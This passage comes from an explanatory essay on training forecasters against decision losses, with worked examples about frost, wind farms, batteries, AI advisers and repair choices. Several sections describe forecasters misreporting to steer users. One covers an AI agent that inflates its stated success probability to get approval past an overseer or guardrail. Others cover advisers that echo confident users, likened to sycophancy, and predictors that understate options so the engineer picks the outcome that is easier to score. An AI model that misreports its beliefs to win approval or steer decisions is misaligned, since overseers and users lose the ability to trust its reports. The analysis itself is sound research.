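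In the farmer's case, with the Brier score in place of the energy score, a report $q$ above 0.2 has an expected loss $(1-w)(q-0.3)^2$ higher than the honest report of 0.3. At $w=0.95$, reporting 0.9 adds only 0.018 to the loss. The truth is still the unique best report, but the gradient toward it is small. At $w=1$ the gradient is zero, and every report above 0.2 has the same expected loss as the truth.

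Mixing the two losses can be useful even when the truth minimizes both, because real forecasters have limited data and networks of limited capacity, and never reach the minimum. The energy score puts most of its training signal where data are plentiful, whereas the decision loss puts its signal where errors lead to bad decisions.

Raeth and Ludwig first tested the mixture on artificial data with a known distribution. Outcomes cluster around 0 and 2.5, and the probability of each cluster depends on an input. Overall, the upper cluster has a probability of 40 percent. Damage occurs above 1, and the user chooses a level of protection between 0 and 1. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples through many small steps, on 1,600 examples.

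Trained on the energy score alone, the model gave the costly cluster too little probability, and the protection level did not rise and fall as much as it should have. At $w=0.95$, the protection level followed the correct curve more closely and the cluster's overall share moved towards 40 percent, although high weights pushed it too far for some inputs. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and with 12,800 examples the two methods had about the same decision loss, as expected if they share a target and differ only in their errors.

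At $w=1$, without the energy score, the model still led to accurate protection levels, but its samples drifted to extreme values when they should have clustered around 0 and 2.5. Like the farmer's 0.9, these forecasts worked well for the one decision but were useless as descriptions of the world.

The second experiment used historical weather data for an offshore wind farm in the Norwegian North Sea. The operator commits to a power level six hours ahead and pays a penalty for any shortfall. The dangerous case is a gale, because turbines shut down above about 22 meters per second and output falls from its maximum to zero. That happens about 5 percent of the time. At $w=0.9$, compared with training on the energy score alone, the diffusion model's results on these windy occasions changed as follows:

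| Measure | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Energy score | 12% |
| Decision loss | 11% |
| Gap between predicted and realized cost | 22% |

Forecasts got slightly worse at wind speeds where output stays at its maximum, because small changes in wind don't affect the decision there and the energy score had only a tenth of its usual weight. Averaged over all weather, the decision loss barely changed.

A simpler generator, which produces its samples in one step, showed consistent gains in gales only with the heaviest shortfall penalty. At that penalty, its forecasts near the shutdown speed were also too high, which Raeth and Ludwig describe as exaggeration that hedges against the penalty. With an unlimited number of samples, the combined loss doesn't reward this exaggeration, because its minimum is the true distribution. Training with ten samples at a time shifts the minimum slightly, and the bound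 on the shift grows without limit as $w$ approaches 1. The exaggeration probably comes from imperfect training, but it would still mislead a user who read the forecast as an honest estimate of wind speed.

The third experiment tested frost protection in Berlin, using day-ahead forecasts and winter records, about a quarter of which had frost. The data already contained plenty of examples near freezing for training with the energy score. Adding the decision loss made the energy score worse and left the average cost mostly unchanged. However, when a missed frost cost twice as much as a false alarm, the one-step generator's forecasts predicted the cost of acting on them about 15 percent better at decision-loss weights of 0.3 to 0.5. The decision loss also corrected a tendency to forecast freezing days as too warm. At weights above 0.5, some forecasts collapsed to a narrow range around the freezing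 point.

The diffusion model did worse on this task. Its forecasts were too cold on freezing days to begin with, and decision training failed to correct them. Raeth and Ludwig have no complete explanation, but they suggest that the samples were already so far below freezing that the decision loss had no gradient, since making a freezing forecast even colder doesn't change the action.

### A model too simple for the truth

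Even when the truth is the best possible report, a trained forecaster can output something else for reasons unrelated to steering events. One reason is that the model can't represent the truth, as in Liu's two-road example, where a badly fitting line leads to better choices than a well-fitting one.

Suppose road B always takes 30 minutes. Road A has just had heavy snow, and its travel time depends on how many hours ago the plow came through. The forecaster can only predict that travel time as a straight-line function of the hours since plowing.

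| Hours since plowing | True time on A | Least-squares line | Line that suits the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70.5 | 33 |
| 1 | 24 | 49.5 | 27 |
| 2 | 21 | 28.5 | 21 |
| 3 | 21 | 7.5 | 15 |

The least-squares line has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 18 minutes, against 29 for the line in the last column. But it leads the driver to choose B after one hour, which wastes 6 minutes. The other line leads to the right choice every time, even though it forecasts 33 minutes for a trip on A that takes 90. B takes 30 minutes, so the driver avoids A either way. Liu similarly notes that, in the original example, adding 5 to the uncertain road's cost everywhere below the switching point would not change the best choice of road.

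The 33 is an error rather than a lie, because the forecaster consists only of a slope and an intercept and contains no better estimate. Training chose between two sets of errors and kept the one with the lower decision loss. A more flexible model removes the conflict, because a curve through all four points is both accurate and right for the driver.

A large network trained on many tasks would be harder to judge, because it might encode the 90 minutes internally and still misreport it as 33, which would leave the driver no worse off.

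### One number in place of a distribution

A shop has to order stock before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 3, and each unit left over costs it 1. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Suppose a network outputs a single number labelled "demand" and the shop orders that much.

The mean demand is 50. Ordering 50 costs $3 \times 12.5 + 12.5 = 50$ on average, because the average shortage and the average surplus are both 12.5. Ordering a little more is worthwhile as long as the chance of selling the extra unit, times 3, exceeds the chance of being stuck with it. The two balance when demand has a 75 percent chance of falling below the order:

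$$F(w) = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75, \qquad\text{so } w = 75,$$

where $F(w)$ is the probability that demand is at most $w$. Ordering 75 costs 37.5 on average. Training on the shop's costs therefore moves the output to 75, however flexible the network is and however much data it has. Swap the two costs and the output becomes 25, although customers are behaving exactly as before.

This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the user receives a probability distribution and optimizes against it. The shop instead receives a single number and treats it as certain. If the network reported the whole distribution, the shop could calculate the order of 75 itself, and the honest report would be optimal again.

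As an estimate of average demand, 75 is 50% too high. It is exactly the level that demand will stay below three times out of four, so the error is in labeling it as the average. The wrong label matters in practice because a manager who used 75 to predict revenue would overestimate sales, and a shop whose costs changed would keep ordering the amount that suited its old costs.

The driver doesn't have this problem. Total travel time is the sum of the times on the roads taken, so the solver needs only the average time for each road. For other problems, even relabelling doesn't help. Liu cites examples with several products in which no single set of demand figures leads to the best order, so the forecaster has to supply more information about the distribution of demand.

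### Numbers that the loss barely constrains

Some features of a forecast hardly affect the decision, so decision training hardly controls them. For example, the SPO loss ignores the overall scale of a cost forecast. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) uses this property to train on only the direction of the cost vector, giving longer vectors more weight. If two roads took 20 and 30 minutes one morning, the targets become 0.55 and 0.83. These are clearly not minutes, so readers can see that the model is no longer predicting travel times.

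*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) studies batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The battery has to end each day with the charge it started with. If it lost no energy, it would sell every unit it bought, and adding the same amount to all the day's prices would change nothing. For a real battery that returns 85 percent of its energy, the effect is small. Raising every price by 1,000 rupees is equivalent to charging 150 rupees for each megawatt-hour bought. The loss therefore depends heavily on how well the forecast predicts which hours are expensive relative to others, and very little on whether it gets the general level of prices right.

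The forecast's level starts to matter when another step in the system uses it directly. India's day-ahead market has a legal maximum price, and Mukherjee and Panda show in a two-period example that lowering forecasts to that maximum can lead to a worse decision. The real prices are 5 and then 10, the maximum is 10, and one round of buying and selling costs 4, so trading earns 1. The forecast is 7 and then 14, which also favors trading. Lowering the 14 to 10 shrinks the predicted price rise to 3, which is less than the cost of trading, so the trader skips a profitable trade.

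| | Forecast | Predicted spread | Action | Profit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 7, 14 | 7 | Trade | 1 | 10 |
| After the cut | 7, 10 | 3 | Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

The cut makes the forecast more accurate but the decision worse. The uncut forecast already has zero training loss on SPO+, the standard substitute for the decision loss, so training could not have lowered that loss by changing it.

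In their main experiment, they trained a linear forecaster on Indian prices with SPO+ plus a squared-error term. SPO+ alone is slightly lower when the forecast prices are too high. For an ordinary regression forecast, it was lowest when the forecast was shifted up by 573 rupees per megawatt-hour, but that shift improved the loss by only about 18 rupees a day out of some 5,500. With the squared-error term added at the weight they used, the best shift fell to 34 rupees per megawatt-hour. The squared-error term should therefore have kept the price level almost right.

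With 150 training steps at each refit, the forecasts for the first year averaged 2,449 rupees per megawatt-hour too high, when the legal maximum price was 12,000 for most of that year. With 5,000 steps, the error fell to 427. Mukherjee and Panda conclude that most of the drift came from stopping training too early. Training moves slowly along a direction where the loss is nearly flat, and weights that look adequate on past data can give badly biased forecasts on new days. A strictly proper loss determines where the minimum is but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

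The error was expensive. The loss is the profit forgone compared with knowing prices in advance, in lakh (hundreds of thousands) of rupees per megawatt of battery per year. Longer training reduced the first-year loss from 6.60 to 4.58, still slightly worse than the 4.45 of the regression the forecaster started from.

They also compared five decision-trained variants with simple statistical forecasts, on 1,158 later days and then on 53 fresh days for which they had fixed the test design before computing any forecasts. The table gives the profit lost for some of them, in the same units:

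| Forecast | 1,158 days | 53 fresh days |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of three statistical forecasts | 2.43 | 2.90 |
| Regression alone | 3.17 | 2.67 |
| Neural network trained on SPO+ | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Linear forecaster trained on SPO+ | 3.09 | 3.13 |

The average beat all five variants on the long test, even when they were given 2,000 steps per refit. It beat the best variant by about 0.7 percent of the profit available with perfect foresight. Mukherjee and Panda had picked the average after exploratory work on the same data, so the long test was not fully independent. On the fresh days, no variant beat the regression or the average, but most of the differences from the average were within the margin of error. Other decision-focused training methods might perform better, and Mukherjee and Panda do not claim otherwise.

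A price forecast that is 2,449 rupees too high is an error if someone reads it as a price. It isn't a lie, since nothing suggests that the forecaster encoded the right level but output a different one. The battery's scheduler mostly used the forecast to identify which hours would be expensive relative to the rest of the day, and the error caused trouble when the price cut used the forecast as a measure of actual prices. Taking each day's average price from the ordinary regression, and only the pattern within the day from decision training, reduced the first-year loss from 6.55 to 4.86 lakh without any extra training steps.

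## Rewards that depend on how the user reacts to the forecast

Decision training never favors a false forecast if the user always takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast they receive. Real users often don't, because some distrust forecasts, some overreact to them, and some have never worked out what their threshold for acting should be. If the training loss reflects how these users behave, a false forecast can have a lower expected loss than the true one, even when nobody can influence the outcome.

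### The farmer who waits for 0.5

Take the distrustful farmer again, who protects the crop only when the forecast is above 0.5. On a night when the forecaster's belief is 0.3, the two reports that matter compare like this:

| Report | Expected Brier score | Farmer's action | Farmer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | Leaves unprotected | 3 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0.25 | Protects | 2 |

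Exaggerating saves the farmer 1 on average and worsens the Brier score by 0.04. A developer might hope that mixing in the Brier score would keep the forecaster honest, as it does with a sensible farmer. Here it doesn't. With weight $w$ on the farmer's cost and $1-w$ on the Brier score, exaggeration has the lower expected loss when

$$w \times 1 > (1-w)\times 0.04, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w > \frac{0.04}{1.04} \approx 0.038.$$

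A decision weight of about 4 percent is enough, but that figure depends on the units of the two losses. If the developer enters the costs in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars, the saving shrinks to 0.01 and the decision weight has to exceed 80 percent. The weight alone therefore doesn't show how strongly the accuracy loss constrains the forecast.

With equal weights and costs in the original units, the best report is just above 0.5 for every belief between about 0.21 and 0.5. The farmer protects on nearly all the right nights, but the forecast is the same for a 25 percent risk as for a 45 percent one. For a nervous farmer who protects whenever the forecast is above 0.05, training lowers the forecast instead. If the belief is 0.1, the honest report costs this farmer 2, while a report of 0.05 costs 1.

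Training rewards these misreports only if it reflects what the farmer actually does, because the developer simulates the farmer's habits or the loss function uses the farmer's actual bills. If the developer instead assumes that the farmer protects at forecasts above 0.2, the reward for exaggeration disappears, and the real farmer still loses an average of 1 on such nights.

### Paying an expert who has a stake

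The same problem arises with human experts who care what their clients decide. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast is above 0.4, and the kickback is worth 0.05 on the Brier scale. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 can report just above 0.4, losing about 0.01 in expected score but gaining the 0.05 kickback.

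Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule. Let $S(q,y)$ be a proper score, counted here as a payment to maximize, and let $b(a,y)$ be the expert's private benefit from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The decision maker pays

$$C(q,y) = S(q,y) - b\big(a(q),y\big).$$

The expert's payment plus private benefit then equals $S(q,y)$, so honesty is optimal again. In the version published in 2012, Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The mayor would pay by the Brier score and deduct 0.05 whenever she rents the hall. She doesn't need to reveal her threshold beforehand, as long as she promises to make the right deduction for whichever venue she picks.

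In decision-aware training, the decision loss has the same role as the expert's stake. Boutilier notes that no deduction is necessary if the expert's interests match the decision maker's and the decision maker acts on them correctly. In that case, which is the sensible farmer's, the only misreports that leave the expert no worse off are those that don't change the decision. For the distrustful farmer, the deduction would cancel the farmer's bill and leave only the Brier score, but a developer who had added the bill on purpose could simply remove it. The compensation rule is more useful when the developer can't remove the source of the stake.

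It also requires knowing the forecaster's stake. If the mayor's estimate of the kickback is off by 0.01, the forecaster can gain at most 0.01 by misreporting, so the report stays within 0.1 of the forecaster's belief. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and shows that the harm to the decision maker is also limited, because small misreports change the decision only near the threshold, where the options are almost equally good.

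Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) prove in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that no finite budget can rule out manipulation entirely when the payer doesn't know the experts' stakes in the decision. In their example, a city asks experts about flood risk before deciding how much to spend on barriers, and some of the experts have ties to construction companies. The unavoidable distortion in the city's spending grows at least in proportion to the experts' stakes divided by the budget for paying them, and it is larger when the decision is more sensitive to their reports. The paper's payment scheme is nearly optimal and gives the strongest incentives for accuracy where the decision is most sensitive.

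### Choosing the approval rule

The mayor's threshold was fixed in advance, but Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what happens when the decision maker can choose the rule. In their model, an AI agent seeks permission to act without human review and reports its probability of success. Its reward is a strictly proper score for the report plus a fixed bonus if it gets approval. The overseer wants to approve exactly those actions for which the agent's actual estimate of success, which may differ from its report, is above some break-even point.

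The overseer could let the probability of approval rise in a straight line with the report (an affine rule). Under the Brier score, this shifts every report by the same amount, except near 0 or 1, and anyone who knew the shift could subtract it. But an affine rule can't refuse everyone just below the break-even point and approve everyone just above it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best rule for the overseer is therefore never affine, as long as the bonus isn't too large, and that it makes honest reporting suboptimal for some agents. In their setup, using the report to decide creates the incentive to misreport, since honesty is optimal for every agent only if the approval rule ignores the report, and such a rule screens nobody.

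The distortion is predictable, however. Suppose a success is worth 8 more than having a person do the task, and a failure 2 less. The break-even probability is then 0.2, as it is for the farmer. Let approval be worth 0.04 in units of the Brier score. An agent exactly at break-even can afford to exaggerate up to the report $r_0$ at which the lost accuracy equals the bonus:

$$(r_0 - 0.2)^2 = 0.04, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_0 = 0.2 + \sqrt{0.04} = 0.4.$$

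Lovén and Tarkoma call this the reserve. If the overseer approves every report of 0.4 or more, agents do best as follows:

| Agent's belief | Accuracy lost by reporting 0.4 | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.19 | 0.0441 | 0.19 | No |
| 0.21 | 0.0361 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.60 | – | 0.60 | Yes |

The overseer approves exactly the right agents, whatever the mix of beliefs among them. If the overseer had set the bar at 0.2, every agent with a belief above zero would have gained by reporting at least 0.2. The overseer could also replace the sharp cutoff with a chance of approval that rises from 0 at a report of 0.3 to 1 at a report of 0.4, and still approve exactly the right agents. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule with a smaller maximum slope sorts the agents perfectly.

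One answer to the worry that the reports are no longer beliefs is that the exaggeration does no damage if the overseer uses the number only to approve or refuse. It does matter when someone else relies on the number, such as a clinician who reads a triage score, an analyst who averages several forecasts or an insurer who sets a premium. A report of 0.4 could come from any belief between 0.2 and 0.4, so no correction can recover the original belief.

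The reassurance also depends on knowing how much approval is worth to the agent. If it is really worth 0.09, agents with any belief above 0.1 will report 0.4, and the overseer will approve actions that fail almost 90 percent of the time. If approval is worth more than 0.64, no cutoff works, because an agent at break-even gains more from approval than it loses by reporting certainty. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the overseer has to estimate this value, which depends on how the agent was trained. They also acknowledge that their model covers only a single interaction. A guardrail would have the same problem if training rewarded a predictor for getting actions past it.

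The model also shows when the farmer's distrust is justified. A threshold of 0.5 is exactly right if the forecaster gains 0.09 whenever the farmer protects the crop, since $0.2+\sqrt{0.09}=0.5$, and it is a mistake only if the forecaster is honest.

### Training an adviser for the team

Researchers have built losses around how people respond to an AI adviser. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) is an early example. It models a user who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and solving the problem alone subtracts 0.5 for the effort. A user who never makes mistakes should then accept any answer in which the AI's stated confidence is at least 0.75. Below that level the user solves the problem alone and the AI's accuracy doesn't affect the score, so training can give up accuracy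 there to do better on the answers the user will accept.

Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on six datasets, including loan applications and hospital deaths. They compared ordinary accuracy training with training on the team's expected utility. In the 12 comparisons:

| Measure | Rose | Fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected team utility | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 0 | 11 | 1 |
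| Team utility from actual right and wrong answers | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Bansal and colleagues describe the conflict between the two measures of utility as a known problem with training on one metric and testing on another. The formula for expected utility suggests a more specific cause. It scores an accepted answer as $2h-1$, where $h$ is the probability the classifier gave to the true answer. Like the absolute-error penalty for frost forecasts, this rewards extreme reports. If a classifier is right 80 percent of the time on a group of cases, it scores an average of 0.36 by stating 80 percent confidence and 0.6 by stating 100 percent. The user accepts the answers in both cases, so their actual average utility is 0.6 in both. Some of the measured improvement therefore probably came from higher stated confidence rather than better decisions.

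On one set of credit data, the simpler classifier learned to make uncertain predictions for every case. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 48 percent, and the user solved every case alone, for a utility of 0.5. The team's utility had been higher with the accuracy-trained classifier, at 0.575.

Bansal and colleagues simulated the user with a formula. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, recruited real people, who answered questions such as which city a photo showed, saw advice and could then revise their answers. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, used as a substitute for an AI's advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model on several thousand responses to predict when people change their minds and by how much. They then used the model to find the adjustment to the adviser's confidence that would make people's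 final answers most accurate. The adjustment made the advice look more confident but never changed the recommended answer.

In the main experiment, 50 Americans on each of four tasks saw either the original or the inflated confidence, at random. Accuracy improved more with the inflated version on nearly all tasks. In a British replication on two of the tasks, the inflated confidence raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. People often ignored advice that was better than their own judgement. On the two tasks in the replication, the advice was right 87 and 90 percent of the time, while unaided Americans were right 71 and 64 percent of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, or whether people would adjust once they got used to the adviser.

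By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that both overconfident and underconfident AI made joint decisions worse, because people followed bad advice or ignored good advice. The results may differ because Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their exaggeration to measured behavior, on tasks where people needed to give the AI's advice more weight. The same distortion can harm other users.

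*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) uses a richer model of trust, in which people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. Amin and colleagues simulated such users from 4,644 human labels of pictures of dogs and everyday objects. Without the AI, the simulated users were right 65.1 percent of the time.

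| Adviser | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained for team performance | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Trained to agree with confident users | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Two specialists, with the more confident one advising | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Training the adviser to improve the team's performance made the adviser less accurate and the team slightly more accurate, as Bansal and colleagues had hoped. The last adviser combines one specialist for cases where users are unsure with another that learns to repeat confident users' answers, including their mistakes. In the simulation, confident users ignore advice, so agreeing with them can help only by making them more willing to listen on other cases. This resembles sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. But the combined adviser was also by far the most accurate, so we can't tell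 from its success how much the agreement contributed.

Advisers can also adapt to their users without misreporting. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) trains an adviser to minimize the team's expected loss, using an estimate of when the person will accept a suggestion, and lets it stay silent when advice wouldn't help. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues review evidence that ordinary calibration doesn't reliably improve assisted decisions. They credit Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez with the explanation that the person may have information that the AI lacks. The proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. For example, when a doctor is 60 percent sure and the AI reports 80 percent, the AI should be right in 80 percent of such cases.

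### Help or manipulation?

Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that their method's inflated confidence could be a useful "nudge", because people are bad at interpreting probabilities and may not understand what 70 percent means. But they also acknowledge that their AI can mislead its users, and they say the method isn't suitable for practical use.

The exaggerated forecast arguably helps the farmer, because it saves money and that is what the farmer wants. People set a clock five minutes fast for a relative who is always late, and few would call that manipulation. If a listener predictably discounts what an adviser says, a number adjusted for the discount may leave the listener with a more accurate belief than the honest number would.

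However, the developer may have misunderstood the farmer. Perhaps protecting the crop really costs 5, because the farmer has to stay up all night before market day. Then 0.5 is the correct threshold, and on a night with a 0.3 risk of frost, the exaggerated report leads the farmer to incur a cost of 5 when doing nothing would have cost 3 on average. The farmer may also compare past reports with what happened. If the predictor's risk estimates are evenly spread between 0.21 and 0.5 and all produce a report just above 0.5, frost will follow only about 35 percent of those reports. The farmer could reasonably respond by raising the threshold, and retraining would then raise the reports again.

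The training method also works for goals that the user doesn't share. If a company that rents out frost-protection equipment trained the forecaster on rental income, training would favor a report above 0.5 every night, even mild ones. This forecaster would exploit the user, and its training would differ from the helpful forecaster's only in the choice of loss.

Requiring calibrated forecasts limits this but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the risk is 0.1 on half of all nights and 0.4 on the other half. A forecaster that can distinguish them but always reports 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, and a sensible farmer will protect every night at a cost of 2 a night. Reporting the actual risks would cut the average cost to 1.5. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies how a forecaster can best steer a decision maker while staying within a limit on calibration error. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision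 Calibration* (2025) requires forecasts to be unbiased whenever they lead a user to a particular action, which makes them safe to follow. The 0.25 forecast is safe in this sense, since the farmer could do no better with that number alone. But the forecaster has still withheld information worth 0.5 a night.

Whether the user knows about the adjustment matters more than whether the number is calibrated. Lovén and Tarkoma's overseer expects inflated reports and sets the threshold accordingly, while the distrustful farmer takes 0.51 to mean a 51 percent chance of frost. A developer who wants to correct the farmer's threshold can do so openly, by reporting 0.3 and recommending that the farmer protect the crop. A distrustful farmer may ignore the recommendation and end up worse off than with the exaggerated forecast. But a farmer with unusual costs can reject the advice and still plan with the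 right probability.

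## Forecasts that determine which outcome is observed

Many people who act on forecasts see only the result of the action they chose, unlike the farmer, who can check every frost forecast in the morning. Suppose a factory has a broken machine and time to try only one of two possible repairs. A predictor estimates each repair's chance of success, the engineer tries the one with the higher forecast, and nobody learns whether the other would have worked. The forecasts therefore determine which outcome the engineer sees, and a predictor can improve its accuracy score if its forecasts lead the engineer to choose a repair whose result is easy to predict.

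### Two repairs, one result

Repair A works half the time and repair B works one time in ten, and the predictor's own estimates match these figures. After each attempt, the factory scores the forecast for the repair that the engineer tried. It uses the quadratic score $1-2(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. (This is the Brier score, rescaled so that higher is better.) If the repair's true chance of success is $p$, the expected score is

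$$1-2p(1-p)\;-\;2(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is the penalty for misreporting. The rest measures how predictable the result is, and is 0.50 for repair A and 0.82 for repair B. This predictor can make the result more predictable by changing which repair the engineer tries, whereas a frost forecaster can't make the weather more predictable.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Engineer tries | Expected score | Chance of success |
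|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.10 (honest) | A | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 (honest) | B | 0.82 | 10% |
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.51 | B | 0.48 | 10% |

Understating A doesn't lower the predictor's accuracy score, because the engineer never tries A and the false forecast is never tested. Overstating B would lower the score, because the engineer does try B. In this case, scoring for accuracy itself rewards the predictor for steering the engineer's choice. The factory's records don't reveal the misreport either, since they show a forecast of 10 percent for B and a repair that works one time in ten.

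The conflict arises only when the better action has the less predictable outcome. If A worked 95 percent of the time, honest forecasts would score 0.905, and steering towards B would reduce it.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. Patients of a certain type have a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. If the predictor reports both risks honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the predictor's expected quadratic score is 0.68. If it instead puts the risk with extra care above 90 percent, the hospital withholds the care because it looks useless, and the expected score for the forecast of 90 percent without care is 0.82.

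Whether training produces this strategy depends on the training method. Ordinary gradient training on past attempts adjusts only the forecast for the repair that the engineer tried. It doesn't push the forecast for A down, but it also can't correct a forecast for A that starts too low. Training favors steering if the gradient runs through the engineer's choice. Selection also favors steering, because a factory that tests several predictors and keeps the one with the best score will keep the one that understates A. Hudson lists this kind of selection pressure among the ways steering could arise unintentionally.

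### Why a better accuracy score doesn't help

Othman and Sandholm first analyzed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They studied a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast, and looked for a score that would lead the predictor to get the truly best action chosen and make an honest forecast for that action strictly optimal. As Hudson restates the result, no symmetric score does both for a single predictor. Symmetric scores, such as the quadratic and logarithmic scores, treat all outcomes alike, so they would stay the same if "success" and "failure" swapped names.

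Getting honest forecasts about every action is harder still. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can make such forecasts strictly optimal if the decision maker chooses without randomness. The forecast for an untried action never affects the score, so the score doesn't penalize errors in it.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove a more general impossibility result that doesn't restrict how forecasts affect outcomes. They also explain why developers would still want a separate forecast for each action. A single forecast that changes its own outcome may have no correct value, but a forecast of what happens *if* the engineer tries repair A has one, as long as the forecast affects the result only through the choice of repair. Scoring rules that reward honest weather forecasts still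 fail to elicit that value.

Markets have the same trouble. In a decision market, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each possible action, and the market cancels all bets on actions that the decision maker doesn't take. Each trader earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that is choosing between solar and wind energy:

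| | Market's chance of profit | Last trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the trader honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because they had nothing to add to the wind forecast. If the trader also falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9. The trader gains by steering the company towards the investment that the market misjudged most, rather than the most predictable one.

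### Sometimes trying the worse repair

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every action some chance and to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the engineer tries the better-looking repair 99 percent of the time and the other one 1 percent of the time. The factory divides the score by 0.99 in the first case and by 0.01 in the second. The predictor's expected score is then

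$$0.99\times\frac{s_A}{0.99}+0.01\times\frac{s_B}{0.01}=s_A+s_B,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the expected quadratic scores of the two forecasts. Honest forecasts earn 0.50 + 0.82 = 1.32. Swapping the repairs' ranks would leave the sum unchanged, so steering has no benefit, while a forecast of 0.05 for A lowers the sum by 0.405.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will study for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded. Developers use the same reweighting when a driver's records cover only the roads taken.

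A decision market must give every action some chance of being taken if each trader is to do best by reporting their true beliefs. Suppose two traders' beliefs differ only about an action that the company will never take. Any given report earns both the same expected score, so the same report is best for both, and it can't match both beliefs. With a single expert, some forecasts are technical exceptions, but arbitrarily close to each one is a forecast that does require giving every action a chance.

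In the factory, choosing B once in a hundred attempts lowers the average success rate only slightly, from 50 percent to 49.6 percent. The loss is much larger if one of the actions is disastrous, and the hospital can't withhold care from one patient in a hundred to train its predictor to forecast accurately. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that tiny probabilities require huge amounts of training data. In the factory, a score for B arrives only once in a hundred attempts and is weighted a hundredfold, so the training signal is very noisy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to take an action everyone now knows to be bad may not be credible.

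This is easier for machine-learning systems that already explore. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulate a decision market whose traders are learning programs, each with part of the relevant information. They train the programs with strictly proper decision scores on problems where the system sees only the result of the action it picked.

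### Selling the expert a share in success

A company that doesn't want to gamble can ask an expert to recommend an action and pay the expert a percentage of the profit. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which other payments would work. In their model, the expert recommends an action and predicts its result. The decision maker (the "principal") follows the recommendation, then pays the expert based on the prediction and the outcome. The payment formula, called a decision scoring rule, is proper if the expert does best by recommending the action that is best for the principal and predicting its result honestly.

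Apart from degenerate cases, every proper rule provably amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. A share might pay 1 dollar per unit of value the principal gains. Giving the expert a fixed number of shares is enough to get the right recommendation. To learn the expert's forecast as well, the principal sells shares at a rising price.

Suppose a share pays 1 if the repair works, and the price starts at zero and rises by 0.5 for each whole share bought, with fractions allowed. The expert keeps buying until the price reaches what a share is worth:

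| Recommendation | Value of a share | Shares bought | Total price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Recommending A is more profitable, and buying exactly one share reveals that the expert gives A a 50 percent chance. In general, an expert who forecasts $q$ buys $2q$ shares for $q^2$ and receives

$$2qy-q^2 \;=\; y-(q-y)^2.$$

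The right-hand side is a bonus of 1 for success minus the ordinary Brier penalty. Because the rule rewards success, it is not symmetric, so Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result does not apply. For these two repairs, any bonus above 0.4 would outweigh B's advantage in predictability. The bonus has to be at least 1 for the rule to work whatever the two chances of success are.

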